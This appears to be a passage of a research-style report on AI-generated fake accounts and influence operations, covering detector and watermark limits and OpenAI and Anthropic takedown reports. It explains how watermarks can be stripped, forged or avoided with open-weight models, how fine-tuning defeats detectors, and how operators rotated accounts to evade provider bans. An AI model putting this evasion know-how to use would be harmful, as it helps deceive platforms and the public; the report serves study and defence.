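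Platforms can still earn money from fakes. According to internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters and summarised by PPC Land, the company projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because anyone could buy verified status from X without a meaningful identity check, according to the legal journal eucrim.

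Platforms also have reasons to remove fakes. Advertisers want to reach real people, and spam drives users away. Fernández told MPs that X does not count the accounts it removes among its 600 million active users. He was "quite confident" that the remaining users were real, but he was unfamiliar with a study one MP cited, which put the inauthentic share at around 12%.

Advertisers now have less information to judge such assurances. The trade body VAB, whose members compete with Meta for advertising, points out that Meta stopped publishing its estimates of false and duplicate accounts in its US financial filings after 2023. One newsletter writer asked whether Meta had cut safety spending by 30% and hoped it would spend more again. In *My First Guest Post*, fellow newsletter writer Jonathan Bellack, a former manager of counter-abuse products at Google, seriously doubted that it would. Meta has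 not published a budget that would show whether the cut happened.

### Fewer outside investigators

Outsiders once did part of the platforms' detection work, often at no charge. Renée DiResta, a former research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes the loss of that help in her September 2026 essay *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*. She writes that the observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Twitter and other companies decided which accounts to remove, then gave researchers the data. Researchers could follow an operation across several platforms, and sometimes disagreed with a company about who was responsible.

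On 26 October 2022 Twitter gave outside researchers posts from six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. The observatory and the Atlantic Council found that 84% of the 705,864 tweets had received no likes. Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after the release, and the programme that supplied the data later closed. The observatory and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, have since shut down too. DiResta blames political pressure for both of these shutdowns.

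In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, but it revealed little else about them. DiResta complains that outsiders can no longer examine the networks that platforms remove. In the podcast *The GoLaxy Revelations*, Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) also linked the growing difficulty of detection to smaller integrity teams at the platforms and the breakdown of cooperation between companies, researchers and government.

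Critics of these bodies consider the closures a gain for free speech. Sarah Rogers, the US under secretary for public diplomacy, accused the Global Engagement Center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The argument is that an agency barred from suppressing lawful speech could do so indirectly by passing complaints to a research group, which would pass them to a platform. Rogers prefers to expose and answer foreign propaganda, and praised X's announcement as an example.

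DiResta, who helped run the research partnership that Rogers accused, replies that the center sent it only 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The partnership forwarded nine to platforms, which ignored some of what it sent, and none of the tips included a request to censor anyone. These numbers make large-scale censorship through this channel implausible. One could still object on principle that a government should not send such tips at all, because a company it regulates may find them hard to ignore. That objection is much weaker against research on accounts that a platform has already removed, which was a large part of the observatory's work.

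Outside reports still help platforms find networks. Fernández acknowledged that such reports had contributed to X's action against accounts that posed as Scottish nationalists but were reportedly run from Iran. X now charges researchers for its data according to how much they use. In Europe, however, the DSA entitles qualified researchers to data from the largest platforms, and the Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta gave them inadequate access, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the same rules, according to its *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

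## Can AI-written posts be recognised or watermarked?

A platform needs strong evidence before it removes an account, and an account's posts are the cheapest evidence to collect. Software can check them for AI writing in two ways. A text detector estimates from style whether a model wrote a post, without help from the company that made the model. Other software uses a key to check for a watermark, which is a statistical pattern that the company places in the text during generation.

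### Guessing from style

Some detectors are classifiers trained on human and AI writing. Others need no such training. They measure how predictable a text is, because language models tend to choose likely words. Both kinds work poorly on social media posts, which are short and informal.

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) compared human tweets on 11 controversial topics with tweets from several language models. The commercial detector GPTZero correctly classified 94.5% of an equal mix of human tweets and tweets by GPT-4o. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 2,000 real tweets to mimic their style, and GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning each model they tried cost at most $26. In a study with 250 participants, readers were right 61% of the time about the original model's tweets and 54% about the fine-tuned model's.

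Even a classifier trained on the fine-tuned model's own output reached only about 72%. A platform would rarely have that output, because an operator can keep the model private. The table shows how three classifiers did on familiar and unfamiliar text. Guessing would score 50% or 0.5.

| Classifier | Familiar text | Unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by Dawkins and colleagues on GPT-4o's tweets | 99.6% accuracy | 50.5% accuracy (fine-tuned GPT-4o) |
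| OSM-Det, made for social media | AUC 0.999 | AUC 0.62 (fox8 posts) |
| Trained on AI imitations of real users | AUC 0.97 | AUC 0.71 (fox8 posts) |

The last two results come from Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. They had language models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, then trained classifiers to tell the imitations from the users' real posts. On data similar to the training data, the best classifier's AUC rose from 0.92 for posts of up to 50 characters to 0.99 for those over 150. Text from the larger of the two language models was harder to detect, so results for small or old models probably overstate how well detectors work.

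Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, found that AI-written posts about disasters were even harder to detect. They tested 14 combinations of detection method and language model, none trained on such posts, and the AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. When they set the thresholds to keep false positives low, the best combination caught only 3.6% of the AI posts.

Training one detector on posts from other disasters raised its AUC to 0.82, but much of the gain apparently came from formatting. A simple classifier that used only seven surface features, such as hashtags, links and length, did nearly as well. When Zhou and Zhan evened out these features in one comparison, the trained detector's AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.59.

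A false-positive rate for one kind of writing is also a poor guide to the rate for another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) found that false positives clustered within particular websites, apparently because page templates triggered the detector. On social media, the errors may cluster among particular people instead. Dawkins and colleagues warn that detectors may wrongly flag some people more often than others, depending on their demographic group or language skills.

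### A limit on every detector

Better detectors might do better, but only up to a point. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit that applies to any detector, however clever:

**AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2**

AUROC is another name for AUC, measured here on texts instead of accounts. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different AI and human writing are. For any set of possible texts, such as all posts without a spelling mistake, there is a probability that an AI text belongs to it and a probability that a human text does. TV is the largest gap between these two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if AI and human writing follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

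The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. AUROC is the area under a graph of the first share against the second. The formula gives the area under the highest graph that this limit allows.

If TV is 0.5, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.875. If TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.595, barely better than guessing. In Sadasivan and colleagues' experiments, estimates of TV consistently fell as models became more advanced. But the limit depends on how much text the detector analyses at once, and a platform can analyse several posts together.

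### Combining an account's posts

Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that detection is possible with enough samples, as long as AI and human writing differ at all. If a detector can examine *n* texts from the same source, the relevant total variation distance (TV) is the one between collections of *n* texts, which approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows.

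Suppose AI and human posts differ only in one trait, which appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts. A detector that checks one post for the trait has an AUC of 0.55. If it counts the trait across 50 independent posts, its AUC is about 0.84, and across 200 posts it is about 0.98. The mining firm's accounts publish five posts a day, so each account provides 50 posts after ten days and 200 after 40. Waiting for better evidence gives the operator more days of use from the account.

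Real classifiers need fewer posts when the differences are larger. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged their classifier's scores over 20 posts from each account in the fox8 dataset and got an AUC of about 0.97. They acknowledge that this was a fairly easy test, since the fox8 bots dated from 2023 and had revealed that they were bots.

A detector with an AUC of 0.97 would still wrongly flag many human accounts on a large platform. If the scores for AI and human accounts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human accounts catches about 63% of the AI ones. If 1% of all accounts are AI, about 39% of the flagged accounts would be AI and the rest human. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against using their models for automatic bans.

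Posting history is therefore enough to make an active account suspicious, but it provides little evidence about a new account or one that rarely posts. Extra posts correct only chance errors. If a genuine user's formal English resembles a model's, it will do so in every post, and a longer history will strengthen the false result. Posts that repeat the same phrases also add less evidence than independent ones.

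### How a watermark works

A watermark deliberately makes AI-written text different from human text, which avoids the problem of models writing more and more like people. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the total variation distance between watermarked and human text can be high, so their limit on detectors need not prevent detection.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, describe a well-known scheme that they had proposed earlier that year. Before a model writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and higher-scoring tokens are more likely to come next. The watermarking software adds three steps:

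1. It combines a secret key with the last few tokens to seed a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary, putting a share *γ* of the tokens on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" one. The split changes as the preceding tokens change.
3. It adds a small amount, *δ*, to the score of every green token, then lets the model choose as usual.

The nudge affects close choices most. If only one word makes sense, the model will usually write it even if it is red.

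A person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens about *γ* of the time, while the watermarked model uses more. To check a text, software with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. If *G* of the *N* tokens are green, the test score is

***z* = (*G* − *γN*) / √(*Nγ*(1 − *γ*))**

The top of the formula is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

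Suppose *γ* is 0.5 and 80% of the tokens are green. A post of 25 tokens has 20 green ones where chance would give 12.5, so *z* is 7.5/2.5, or 3.0. A passage of 200 tokens has 160 green ones where chance would give 100, so *z* is about 8.5. For a fixed share of green tokens, *z* grows with the square root of the length.

About one in 490 unmarked 25-token posts would have at least 20 green tokens by chance. If ten million genuine users each published one such post a day, the test would wrongly flag about 20,000 posts daily. For the 200-token passage, the corresponding probability is below one in a quadrillion.

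These calculations assume that tokens are drawn independently. The usual conversion from *z* to a probability uses a bell curve and would have given one in 740 for the short post. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise warns that *z*-scores lead to more false positives than expected.

A watermark detector can also combine an account's posts. At Musser's 40 tokens per post, one of the mining firm's accounts writes 200 tokens a day. A watermark of this strength would expose a fully AI-written account within a day, if the model watermarked its output, nobody rewrote the posts and the platform could use the key.

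### SynthID-Text and the commercial watermarks of 2026

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, uses the same kind of key but chooses words differently. The model draws several candidates according to its normal probabilities, then selects one through a knockout tournament in which the key and the preceding tokens determine the scores. A detector with the key can check whether a text contains unusually many high-scoring words.

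According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the system has one mode that sacrifices some quality for a stronger mark and another that preserves quality. Google DeepMind tested the second mode on about 20 million live responses from its Gemini model. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked text. This is good evidence that a company can watermark text without making its users less satisfied, but the trial didn't test whether anyone could detect the mark in a short social media post.

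Anthropic adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026. The company's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that detection works poorly on short samples and on factual passages that leave little choice of words. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. By early December its list of marked models included older ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

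OpenAI took a narrower approach in October. Its system, textGrain, marks eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for users in the EU, but is optional for customers who connect their own software through OpenAI's API (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). An operator who runs accounts with software would normally use the API and has no reason to opt in.

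*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

Judging by these figures, the signal is much weaker than in the green-list example. If the detector's scores follow a bell curve and grow with the square root of length, as *z* does, a typical 200-token passage scores about 3.2 instead of 8.5. The table extends the estimate to 40-token posts, on the assumption that the edited passages in OpenAI's test were also 200 tokens long.

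| Text from one account | Share caught, unedited | Share caught, a quarter of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| One post (40 tokens) | 18% | 4% |
| Five posts (200 tokens) | 80% | 17% |
| 27 posts (1,080 tokens) | over 99% | 80% |

By this estimate, moderate editing delays detecting an account by several days but doesn't prevent it. The estimate covers only posts from a watermarked model. A 1% false-positive rate would also still be too high for automatic removals.

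A platform also needs access to the detector. As of early December, Anthropic offered its detector only in a private preview. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, police, media, fact-checkers and independent researchers as examples of eligible organisations, and doesn't mention social media platforms. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* also describes giving researchers access first.

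Outsiders can't easily detect a watermark without the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to establish from prompts and responses alone whether Claude Fable 5.1 carried the watermark that Anthropic had announced. A published test found nothing in any of ten initial configurations. A redesigned test found a pattern, but the planned analysis was inconclusive because the model had refused 44% of the requests, with refusal rates that varied between versions of the prompt. An unwatermarked model from another company also produced a pattern of similar size. A platform has little hope of settling the question from the posts it happens to receive if an auditor can't do so with thousands of chosen prompts.

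### Rewriting, forgery and unmarked models

Changing one word in a watermarked text also weakens the watermark in the next few words, because their scores depend on the words before them. Anthropic expects its watermark to partly survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that this weakness is general. A watermark is "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without significantly damaging the text. Strong watermarking is impossible under two main assumptions. First, the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good response. Second, the attacker can make small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving the text's quality and can eventually lead to any other good response. Both assumptions become easier to satisfy as models improve. The second is doubtful when only a few good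 responses exist, but such texts have little room for a watermark.

Zhang and colleagues also removed three existing types of text watermark with only a minor loss of quality. Watermarks can still be useful, because the theorem concerns an attacker who tries to remove them. DC Weekly's operators might not have tried, since they published articles with the model's notes still in them.

Forgery causes the opposite error. Someone who learned enough about a watermark's pattern, through what researchers call "watermark stealing", could add it to text that the model never wrote. The mining firm could then make a real critic's statement look AI-generated, and a longer statement would make the false result more convincing. This is another reason for a platform not to remove an account because of a watermark alone.

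Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can turn off watermarking, because they control the software that chooses each word and adds the watermark. Some researchers have trained the model itself to produce a watermark, but an operator can choose a model without this training.

The availability of open-weight models limits both how much watermarking can add to an operator's costs and the effect of monitoring. The platforms' takedown reports help show how often real campaigns use these models.

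### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for systems new to the market and on 2 December 2026 for existing ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

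The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026) lists two exemptions from the EU AI Act's content-marking requirement. One is for systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially change what the user wrote, and the other is for systems that the law authorises to detect or prevent crime. The article also reports that the EU had not finished its common technical standards. Companies have signed a voluntary code of practice, which had around 190 signatories by Anthropic's count in August.

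Article 50(2) applies to the AI provider. It doesn't require a social media platform to look for marks or to act on them.

Under a separate EU rule, those who publish AI-generated text must sometimes label it visibly. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* explains that the rule generally applies only to text that informs the public about certain matters of public interest. Even then, no label is needed if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. The mining firm's posts about a permit might need a label, and the firm could hardly use the exception without revealing who was responsible for them. But a firm that invents residents to hide its role is unlikely to label their posts.

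California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to generative AI services with more than one million monthly users. It requires them to embed hidden disclosures, offer visible ones and provide a public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These duties cover AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text, according to the National Law Review. The law could therefore help identify a fictional resident's profile picture, but not the resident's posts. Further provisions for large online platforms begin on 1 January 2027, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). Legislators were already considering changes when the first duties took effect, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports.

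### Genuine users who write with AI

Even a perfect test for AI writing would not reliably identify fake accounts, which deceive readers about who is speaking. It would flag a resident of a mining town who asks a model to translate her objections into English, although she is a real person expressing her own views. It would also miss an employee who writes every post for 100 invented residents without using AI.

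Watermarks can make a translated post look more suspicious than it is, because Claude chooses every word of a translation and so the whole text carries the mark. Proofreading may change too few words for the watermark to be detectable. Anthropic states that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who uses Claude to tidy up a human-written press release could also give it an AI signature.

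Zhou and Zhan describe a disaster victim who uses a language model to correct or translate a call for help. A platform that rejected AI-written posts could hide the message from rescuers. A person can also post a false rumour without AI, so a post isn't trustworthy just because a person wrote it.

Suppose 1% of a platform's ten million accounts are synthetic, and 10% of the genuine users write with AI. Even a flawless detector of AI-written text would flag 990,000 genuine accounts along with all 100,000 synthetic ones. Only about 9% of the flagged accounts would be synthetic, and that share would fall as more genuine users wrote with AI.

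Evidence of AI writing is more useful for contradicting an account's claims, such as that its owner writes everything by hand, than for linking accounts to each other. Anthropic's watermark contains no information about the user or their organisation, so finding it in the posts of 100 supposed residents would not show that they had the same operator.

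## What have AI companies found in their own takedowns?

A watermark helps only after a post is public, but the company that runs a model can also watch how customers use it. OpenAI and Anthropic ban customers they catch supporting influence operations and publish reports on some cases. Operators use the models for office work as well as for writing posts, so the reports contain unusual detail about how many people an operation employs and how its managers judge the results.

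### What a model provider sees

Platforms usually discover an operation once its posts are circulating. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that a model provider may notice it earlier, while the operator is still choosing targets and writing drafts. Operators also show chatbots documents they would never post. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions that required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. Another user, probably in Russia, pasted in a manager's corrections to draft articles.

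An AI provider can't track text after a customer copies it out. Investigators then have to search the web for matching posts, or ask platforms and journalists what happened. OpenAI found comments that one user had generated with ChatGPT posted word for word on X and Telegram, but could not establish how they had got there. A provider also can't see what the same operator does with another company's model, or with an open-weight model on private hardware.

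Many of the requests an AI company sees look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a grey zone of tasks, such as translating a text or creating a website, that may be abuse, depending on the context.

### Three hundred operators in one province

The most revealing work reports came from a single ChatGPT account, whose user OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report that described much the same campaign as already under way.

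The campaign was part of what the user called "cyber special operations". One report claimed that 300 operators in the user's province were working on Chinese and foreign platforms, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. At Musser's average wage, which is based on Russian pay, 300 full-time employees would cost about $13,000 a day. The teams also said they had tried open-weight Chinese models on their own machines, but OpenAI could not confirm this. If both claims are true, the operation still needed a large staff even though it could generate text almost for free.

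Much of the work these people described went beyond writing posts. They provoked a dissident into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives and circulated photos of the posters online. According to the user, operators once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident to keep quiet.

The user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts had received more than 300 shares or comments. Even by that fairly low standard, fewer than 0.3% of the posts succeeded. Staff who report to a superior have a strong incentive to exaggerate their results, so this admission is more credible than a claim of success would be.

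OpenAI found even less when it searched for the campaign against Takaichi. No version of the campaign's YouTube video had more than four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108. OpenAI's evidence was probably incomplete, because by the user's count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. Replacing them at $2 each, the price in the mining example, would cost about $400, or about 3% of the 300 operators' daily wages.

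Shares and views are a poor measure of harassment, however, because a campaign can succeed by silencing one person even if nobody shares its posts. The operators said they had reported a dissident's replies to X. X had restricted his account, and a search for his name brought up impostors, but OpenAI could not confirm what had caused the restriction.

### Rating the spread of an operation

Both companies rate most of their cases on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. Its six categories are based on how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts.

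| Category | How far the operation spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no outside audience | Comments and cartoons about US tariffs |
| Two | Several platforms, with no outside audience | A French agency's false news sites |
| Three | Several platforms, with signs of an outside audience | A false research institute |
| Four | Established media outlets | Articles by invented journalists |
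| Five | A response from a prominent person | A school hoax in Peru |
| Six | A concrete consequence, such as a change in policy | None of the cases described here |

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group generated comments and images that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other criticised US tariffs and technology policy, and one of its users described the group's social media accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI didn't say how many social media accounts or posts either group had produced, but it found that most of the posts it could identify drew little or no engagement.

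The people behind the data-centre posts probably worked in the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They gave ChatGPT a work report on how to keep Facebook accounts from being taken down. The report recommended believable personas with daily lives, backup accounts and separate activity for each account, so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. In the earlier notation, they were spending money on *g* to extend *D*.

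OpenAI has a commercial interest in the debate over data centres because it depends on them. Related accounts had also falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting genuine public concerns, and a few Chinese accounts with no audience are not evidence that foreign propaganda created the opposition to data centres.

### Seventy news sites and a thousand accounts

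The Category Two cases in Anthropic's September report had much more infrastructure. Anthropic traced one to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The network had about 70 false news sites, each with a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts that posted comments. A single Claude account supported the whole network. Claude wrote original articles and rewrote real ones, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

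At the late-2026 price of Claude Haiku 5.5, those articles would cost about $9 to generate, if each required 3,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. The 320 X accounts would cost $640 at $2 each, before the cost of running them or the websites. (Anthropic didn't say which model the agency used, and older ones cost more.)

On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. The agency had adjusted the tone for each region, but the shared timing and subject still exposed the network. Investigators could also connect the sites because the agency had registered their domains within ten weeks and hosted them all through one deployment. Close registration dates and shared hosting, which better writing does not hide, had also linked the fox8 network's websites in 2023.

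Anthropic rated the network Category Two because it found little engagement from real readers, and said it had disrupted the operation early. But the September report covers bans from December 2025 onwards, so the agency apparently kept its access for at least 11 weeks after the three-minute lapse. The network published 8,913 articles that drew little engagement, so it may have failed for reasons other than the ban.

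The Malaysian case is closer to the mining firm's network. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to a platform for managing about 1,000 fake X accounts. The software warmed up each account before use and regularly renewed the account's internet address. It also combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The company built its control panels with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used Claude to rewrite stories for a false news outlet, Malaysia Pulse.

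AI therefore reduced the cost of building the software as well as the cost of writing the content. The saving on software belongs mainly in *F*, the fixed costs, and partly in *g* if the software replaced people who would otherwise have managed the accounts. The size of the saving is unknown because Anthropic published no figures on staff or on how long the accounts survived. Anthropic found no evidence that the content had reached authentic communities.

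### From a false institute to the European Parliament

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, sometimes with the wrong author's name attached. Copying text this way, as DC Weekly did before it switched to AI, is cheaper than generating it with a language model.

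The operators in Russia used ChatGPT mainly for posts and comments promoting the institute, and those posts led OpenAI to the rest of the operation. Typical posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three. As an outside check, Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that researchers said the institute had falsely claimed them as affiliates.

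OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, describes two more operations. The Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines", used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, though few of them may have read the articles. The same operators also produced batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two.

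NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that one invented author had posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can publish without prior review. Stronger evidence that the articles could convince editors comes from the Middle East Monitor, which ran at least 21 articles by four of the false authors, according to NBC News. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets, which would have been much harder for them a few years ago. In this case, the better writing may have mattered more than the money saved on writers.

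OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating to the Russian operation, "Dark Clark". The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. They claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in the name of an education authority in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

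This hoax needed an email address and a good understanding of Polish resentments, but no network of social media accounts. Dark Clark also relied on people it recruited in Latin America to do research for a front organisation, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk reports that much of the organisation's published material was the recruits' original work. OpenAI warned that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the rating depends on the parts of the story that outsiders could confirm.

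Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded from 30 operations over two and a half years that those that get material into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but it is partly true by definition, because the scale used to rate the operations puts one in Category Four if it gets an article into an established outlet, however few people read it.

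The February report describes a Russian operation that OpenAI called "Fish Food", which used one prompt to generate seven tweets. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI rated this operation Category Three. It rated another operation Category Four because African news sites had published its articles, although its largest Facebook Page had about 3,000 followers.

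### Influence sold as a service

Several of these operators were businesses. Anthropic describes "influence as a service", in which a firm produces covert propaganda for paying clients, who can deny involvement. The French agency's network supported different political sides in different countries, which suggests that it had several customers or that none of its customers had a consistent ideology. A Kenyan operator used the same template for political posts and shop promotions, asking Claude for exactly 50 tweets at a time.

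Prices rarely become public. An exception is the "Fish Food" operation, which OpenAI linked to Rybar, a Russian network with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. A user asked ChatGPT to help draft commercial proposals for campaigns in Africa, and the most ambitious had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. The proposals included local agents and large public events as well as online activity. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried them out. At the prices calculated earlier, generating 10,000 unreviewed messages a day would cost less than $1,000 a year, a tiny share of such a budget.

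The Malaysian platform was designed to produce the kind of activity contractors need to show clients. It let its user choose how many artificial views a target received, and Anthropic saw a request for one million views on the prime minister's account. Its control panel reported millions of views for one senior official. Anthropic could not verify these numbers, and a customer who mistook artificial views for public interest would greatly overestimate the campaign's effect.

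### What a ban costs the operator

A banned customer can open another account. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, using a program to request invented news stories in fixed batches. At Musser's estimate of $6.84 in staff time per detection, losing all 29 would cost about $200. Anthropic expects this operator to try again and has built software to recognise the same pattern of use.

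Other operators use a different company's model. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI first exposed in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI banned more of the operation's accounts and found that the operator had also made videos with other companies' AI tools. Anthropic discovered the Kenyan operator after OpenAI sent it a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. Both companies have also found traces of Politology, a Russian organisation linked to the former Wagner network. Anthropic found them in a radio propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI, less certainly, in Dark Clark. If both are right, each company saw only part of the organisation's work.

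A refusal may cause even less delay than a ban. The campaign against Takaichi was under way about two weeks after ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and OpenAI found no sign that its models had generated the posts. The user might have needed those two weeks even with ChatGPT's help.

Bans do more damage to an operation when they lead to action against the rest of it. A model provider can stop an operator from generating text, the cheapest part of the work, but only X can remove 1,000 X accounts. Anthropic therefore shares account names, domains and technical evidence with platforms and other companies. It also named the French agency and the Turkish company. An advertising agency with ordinary clients has a reputation to lose, but a police department that runs propaganda campaigns probably fears exposure less.

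### Why low engagement is weak evidence of failure

Anthropic rated eight of the nine influence operations in its September report: one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. None of the first five operations that OpenAI exposed, in May 2024, scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. These ratings suggest that AI alone doesn't give an operation an audience, but they cover only the operations that the companies caught and chose to publish.

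Suppose that out of 100 operations, 80 fail and 20 succeed. If providers catch half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will find 40 failures and two successes. Their reports would show a failure rate of 95%, although the true rate is 80%. Successful operators might well be harder to catch, since the care that makes an account convincing may also hide its use of AI.

The published cases could also overstate the audience that a typical operation reaches. Anthropic says it selected its most notable and novel cases, and less interesting operations may have had even smaller audiences. Successful operations also attract journalists and researchers, who can tip off a provider. Anthropic's investigation in the Central African Republic, its only Category Four case, began with such a tip.

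Early bans also make low engagement harder to interpret. If a company removes an operator before the accounts have gained followers, low engagement may be a result of the ban and not a sign that the method doesn't work. This explanation is more convincing for the roughly 255 synthetic accounts that Anthropic found at the pilot stage of a surveillance project than for the French agency's thousands of articles.

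The companies themselves rate the operations they take down, and the ratings are not entirely consistent. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, although it found no evidence that the videos had reached an audience beyond the channels that posted them. It put the Malaysian platform, which had also spread across several services without reaching an outside audience, in Category Two. A company may want low ratings to show that its models cause little harm, or high ratings to show that its investigators stop serious threats. Reporters and outside researchers can check some of the public posts, but not the private conversations or the cases that a company decided not to publish.

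Operators who run open-weight models on their own machines and never use a commercial chatbot are the least likely to appear in these reports. A social media platform may still find them, because it can see their accounts regardless of which model wrote the posts.

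## What have platforms removed since AI agents began running accounts?

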